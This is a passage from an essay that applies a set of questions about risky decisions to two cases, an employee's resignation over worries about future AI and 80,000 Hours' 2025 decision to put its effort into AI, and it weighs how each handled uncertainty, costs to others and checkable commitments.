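Coxon does well on the third question, since he raised his concerns internally and considered a safety job before he resigned. He also does well on the fourth, because although he gave up a great deal of money, he was young, easy to employ and still owned shares in OpenAI. On the first, he said clearly that he feared future systems, not present ones, and he did not accuse Anthropic of already cutting corners. The second is harder to answer. His bosses presumably argued for staying, but they had an interest in keeping him, and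 Kokotajlo had already chosen to leave a similar job. On the fifth, he has told companies what he wants them to do, but an outsider would also want to know what would persuade him that he had been wrong to leave. The size of his audience should not affect the verdict, because he couldn't have counted on it when he decided.

The other case is an organisation, 80,000 Hours, which decided in 2025 to put its effort into AI, the problem it had ranked as most pressing since 2016. It thought that AI about as capable as people could plausibly arrive by 2030, but called this "far from guaranteed". It also thought that there was limited time to influence AI before governments and companies fixed the laws and norms around it, and that it could help more people use that time. It called the change a bet that might not pay off, which is a good answer to the first question.

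80,000 Hours compared more than two options, since it also considered a separate website for AI and left that possibility open. Critics could object once it announced the plan publicly, but by then it had already decided. One reader wrote that 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years becoming an adviser to people with many different concerns, and that newer groups could not quickly replace it. 80,000 Hours replied that its old articles would stay available, and that its website did not reflect how urgent it thought AI was.

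That objection is relevant to the fourth question. If the bet fails, much of the loss will fall on people who wanted careers in other fields and got less help, and on the people they would have helped. 80,000 Hours admitted that these fields would be more neglected and invited others to fill the gap, but could not make anyone do so.

Its answer to the fifth question is the weakest. It promised to identify signs that the plan was going wrong, such as new information about the course of AI or about how effective its own work was, and said it would need a fairly strong reason to change its overall approach. Because it gave no date or figure for those signs, its staff could explain away almost any disappointing result. They could have made the promise easier to check by saying, for example, that they would reconsider if fewer than a stated number of the people they advised had found useful work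 in AI safety by the end of 2026.
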